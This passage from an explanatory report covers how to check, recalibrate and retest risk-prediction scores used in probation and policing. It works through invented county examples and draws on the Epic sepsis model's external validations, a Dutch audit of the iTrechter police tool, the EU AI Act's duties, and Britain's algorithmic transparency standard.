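Intervals calculated this way include the true rate about 95% of the time. This one lies well below 30%, so the score is too high for this group. If the office had only 20 such people and four had been arrested, the interval would run from about 2% to 38%. The formula is rough for such small numbers, but any reasonable alternative would also give an interval that includes 30%. A small office may have to pool cases from several years or from neighbouring offices, though this could mix periods or places in which the score performs differently.

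One group is not enough to show what is wrong. In both of these invented counties, 18% of the people scored at 30% had a new arrest:

| Predicted risk | People | Arrests expected | Arrests in county A | Arrests in county B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 27 (5%) | 60 (12%) |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 36 (18%) | 36 (18%) |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 34 (34%) | 24 (24%) |

In county A, the odds of arrest in every group are about half what the score predicts, so a base-rate correction would fix the score. In county B, the score exaggerates the differences between people, so it needs new weights. Halving everyone's predicted odds there would lower the first group's predicted risk from 10% to about 5%, although 10% was roughly right.

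The same table gives the precision at whatever cut-off officers use. If county A starts weekly visits at a score of 50%, officers will visit 100 people, of whom 34 would have had a new arrest, and miss the other 63 of the 97 people who would have had one. If the county lowers the cut-off to 30%, officers will visit 300 people and reach 70 of the 97, but precision will fall from 34% to 23%. The better cut-off depends on how many visits officers can make and how harmful it is to miss a case.

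An average can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose the 200 people scored at 30% in county A were 120 men and 80 women, and that 30 of the men and six of the women had a new arrest. The rate for men is 25%, with an interval of about 17% to 33%, so the original 30% may have been right for them. The rate for women is 7.5%, with an interval of about 2% to 13%. If the county lowered all 200 predictions to 18%, it would probably make the score less accurate for the men and leave it too high for the women.

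The analyst should choose which groups to compare before she looks at the results. If she tests 20 groups at the 95% level, on average the score will look wrong for one of them by chance, even when it is right for all of them.

### Outcomes that officers have already changed

Officers were trying to change the same outcomes that these comparisons treat as a measure of people's risk. Suppose 100 of the 200 people had weekly visits, and ten of them had a new arrest. The other 100 had only monthly visits, and 26 of them had a new arrest. The interval for the second group's rate is about 17% to 35%, so the score may have been right about what happens under light supervision.

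The gap between 10% and 26% does not measure what the visits achieved either, because officers chose whom to visit. The visits prevented more than 16 arrests if officers picked the people who worried them most, but may have prevented fewer if they picked people who were likely to keep appointments.

The analyst can get closer to the answer by using cases from before the weekly visits began, if little else has changed. She can also compare people just above and just below an old cut-off, as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia, because these people differ little except in how the authorities treated them. The most reliable method is to assign borderline cases to weekly or monthly visits at random. Few agencies would do this with the people they consider most dangerous, and with good reason.

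Closer police attention can also increase recorded arrests, so the analyst needs to know how closely the authorities watched each person, regardless of whether she expects that attention to raise or lower the number.

### Refitting, rejecting and testing again

If the score ranks local people well but its percentages are wrong, the developer can correct the percentages or estimate new weights. Somebody then has to test the new version on cases that weren't used to make those changes, because a formula nearly always looks more accurate on the data used to fit it. For example, the agency could refit the score on people who started probation in 2023 and test it on those who started in 2024.

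Sometimes the right decision is not to use a score. If arrests in the area are a poor guide to offending, refitting the score won't help, because the new weights would only predict arrests better. A score may also add too little to what staff can already do. Durham police in England used a tool called HART to predict reoffending. Sayer and colleagues cite an evaluation that found HART only marginally better than custody sergeants at assessing medium-risk suspects.

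A score that passes still needs retesting, because crime, police practice and recording software change. For a 12-month score, testing once a year seems sensible, with an extra test after any change to the software or the law. Agencies tend not to budget for this. Durham stopped using HART because it could not afford to keep refreshing the tool. Sayer and colleagues also advise that the people who built a model should not review it.

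### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a widely used score that failed local tests comes from American hospitals. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment can save the patient's life. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

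*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of only 0.63. At the standard alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). At those rates, 1,000 hospitalisations with 70 cases of sepsis would produce alerts for about 23 patients with sepsis and 170 without it.

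In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. He did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but a hospital that had first written down its own definition of sepsis could have seen that Epic's figure was for a different outcome.

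The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an alert could reach a doctor who had already started treatment. Such alerts would make the model look useful in a test but give the doctor no new information.

Michigan was not an exception. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65. Results differed greatly between hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

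In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. The improvement is large, but the study does not show how much of it came from local tuning, because no site ran the new version untuned.

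Even after tuning, hospitals needed different cut-offs. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% if it had used Emory's cut-off. Precision at these cut-offs was between 13% and 26%, so at least three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis at most of the sites.

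The results also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, because the new version is unreliable in that situation. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A doctor there who knows only the AUC of 0.82 would not know that they were excluded.

A score's measured accuracy also depends on what the test counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, reports an AUC of 0.86 at one centre when researchers counted each hospitalisation once, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction. Precision fell from 14.5% to about 4%. The lower figures better reflect the experience of a nurse who must respond to each alert as it arrives. An agency testing a score that police recalculate every few weeks would face the same choice between counting people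 and counting assessments.

The alerts may also have affected the outcomes. The 2026 study counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if doctors ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, so a large effect is unlikely, but the old version had already been sending alerts at all four sites. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, without showing anyone the results, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. An agency that has not yet introduced a score can run it silently first.

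By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. The 2026 study did not examine whether the new version saves lives.

### What to tell officers, and what to record

An officer does not need the whole validation report. She needs to know whom the agency tested the score on, what happened to them and where the test does not apply. For a score that county A has corrected and tested again, a short statement next to the result might read:

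> We tested this score on 790 adults who started probation in this county in 2024. Of the 190 people scored at 18%, 35 had a new arrest within 12 months. Most of them had monthly visits. We have not tested it on people under 21, and it does not take mental illness into account. We will test it again in March 2027.

The AUC is deliberately left out because an officer cannot apply it to an individual client. On Steinmetz and colleagues' rating scale, a tool reaches the third of four levels for bias and robustness only if its users know the conditions in which they should and should not use it. We do not know whether such a statement would change officers' decisions. Before relying on the statement, the agency could ask a few officers what the 18% refers to and for which of their clients they would doubt that figure.

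The agency also has to collect data to judge whether officers override the score wisely. For every case, including those where the officer accepts the score, it should record the score she saw, the software version, the facts entered, her decision and the outcome. For each override, it should also record the direction and the reason, with separate codes for a fact the score lacks, an error in the records, a policy, and an aim other than preventing the predicted outcome. In a sample of cases, officers could record their own view before they see the score. Otherwise the agency cannot tell whether an officer changed her mind because of the score or already agreed with it.

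Some of these records are missing for iTrechter, a tool used by Dutch police. It searches data from sensors, such as number-plate cameras, for patterns that may indicate crime. It flags vehicles and does not score people, so most of the validation procedure does not directly apply. *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026), by the Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), examined how a motorway police team uses the tool. Officers decide from experience which hits to follow up, and a single hit is not enough to justify using police powers.

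The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or in part. A prosecutor has to approve each search profile in advance, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police do not track what hits from this team's profiles lead to, so nobody can work out how many hits officers follow up or how many of those produce a result. The team adjusts its profiles from experience, which may well improve them. Somebody has to look at a profile again when it expires, but that person still needs outcomes to judge it by.

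### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, will make some of these checks legal duties. It classes systems that assess someone's risk of offending or reoffending for law-enforcement authorities as "high-risk". The duties fall partly on the *provider*, who develops the system or has it developed, and partly on the *deployer*, who uses it. An agency that has software built for itself and puts it into service under its own name can be both provider and deployer.

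Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how the system performs for particular groups of people. They would therefore contain much of what belongs in a statement of tested conditions, but they are written for the deployer, who would still have to pass the information on to officers.

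Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and disregard or override it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and monitor how the system works. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

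None of these three articles expressly requires a deployer to compare predictions with local outcomes before officers start using a score. Article 10 comes closer by requiring the provider's data to reflect the geographical and social setting of the intended use as far as the purpose demands. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

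It is uncertain whether they will apply to simple statistical scores. The Act covers a system only if the system "infers" from its input how to generate output such as predictions. The Dutch inspectorate concluded that OxRec does this, because its developers used past records to find the relation between people's characteristics and reoffending. Much of machine learning also works this way.

Bijlsma and colleagues find this broad reading persuasive at first sight but consider a narrower one defensible. In Cox regression, people decide which facts go into the formula and how they combine, and the computer only estimates the weights. A neural network can identify young men with many convictions as a separate risk group without anyone specifying that combination. But some methods that everyone calls machine learning, such as a common type of spam filter, also only estimate weights, which makes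 it difficult to draw the line there. The European Commission's guidelines favour a broad reading but are not binding.

The inspectorate also decided that STATIC-99R and the two other scores for sexual offences fall outside the Act because people wrote their rules. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt this too. The exemption for rules written by people seems meant for simple operations such as sorting a database, and these scores are also based on statistical research. A score that an officer fills in on paper would fall outside the Act anyway, because the Act covers only machine-based systems.

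The Act's definition of AI could cover ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals if read broadly, or exclude scores that affect whether a person goes to prison, the kind of use the Act classes as high-risk, if read narrowly. The EU's Court of Justice will have to decide. An agency has no reason to wait for that decision before testing a score, because a wrong percentage does the same harm whether or not the formula counts as AI.

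### Britain's transparency record

Britain has instead tried publishing information about the algorithms its public bodies use. The government launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Public bodies fill in a template with a short description for the general public, followed by technical details, and the government publishes the completed records online. Taking part was voluntary when Zilka and colleagues wrote about the standard in 2023.

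Researchers interviewed ten people from police organisations and six from commercial ones in early 2022, while the government was still testing the template. Most saw some benefit. Forces could learn from one another's tools, and filling in the template might make them think harder about possible harm. Since the interviewees had volunteered, they may have been more favourable to openness than police in general.

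Some worried that the work would become an administrative burden, that suppliers would refuse to reveal trade secrets, or that criminals could exploit details of some tools. Several worried about publishing accuracy figures without enough context. One police interviewee said "60% doesn't sound very good at all". Whether it is good depends on what the 60% measures and how well officers do without the tool, so the sensible response is to publish that information with the figure.

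The government later added fields to the template for a model's performance and for how complete and representative its data are. An officer or analyst in another force could use these to find out where a tool had been tested before their own force bought it. The record can help a force decide which tools are worth testing, but it does not replace the test, because it describes results from other forces' cases. Filling it in takes time, but one commercial interviewee said of the template's questions that "we should be doing that anyway".
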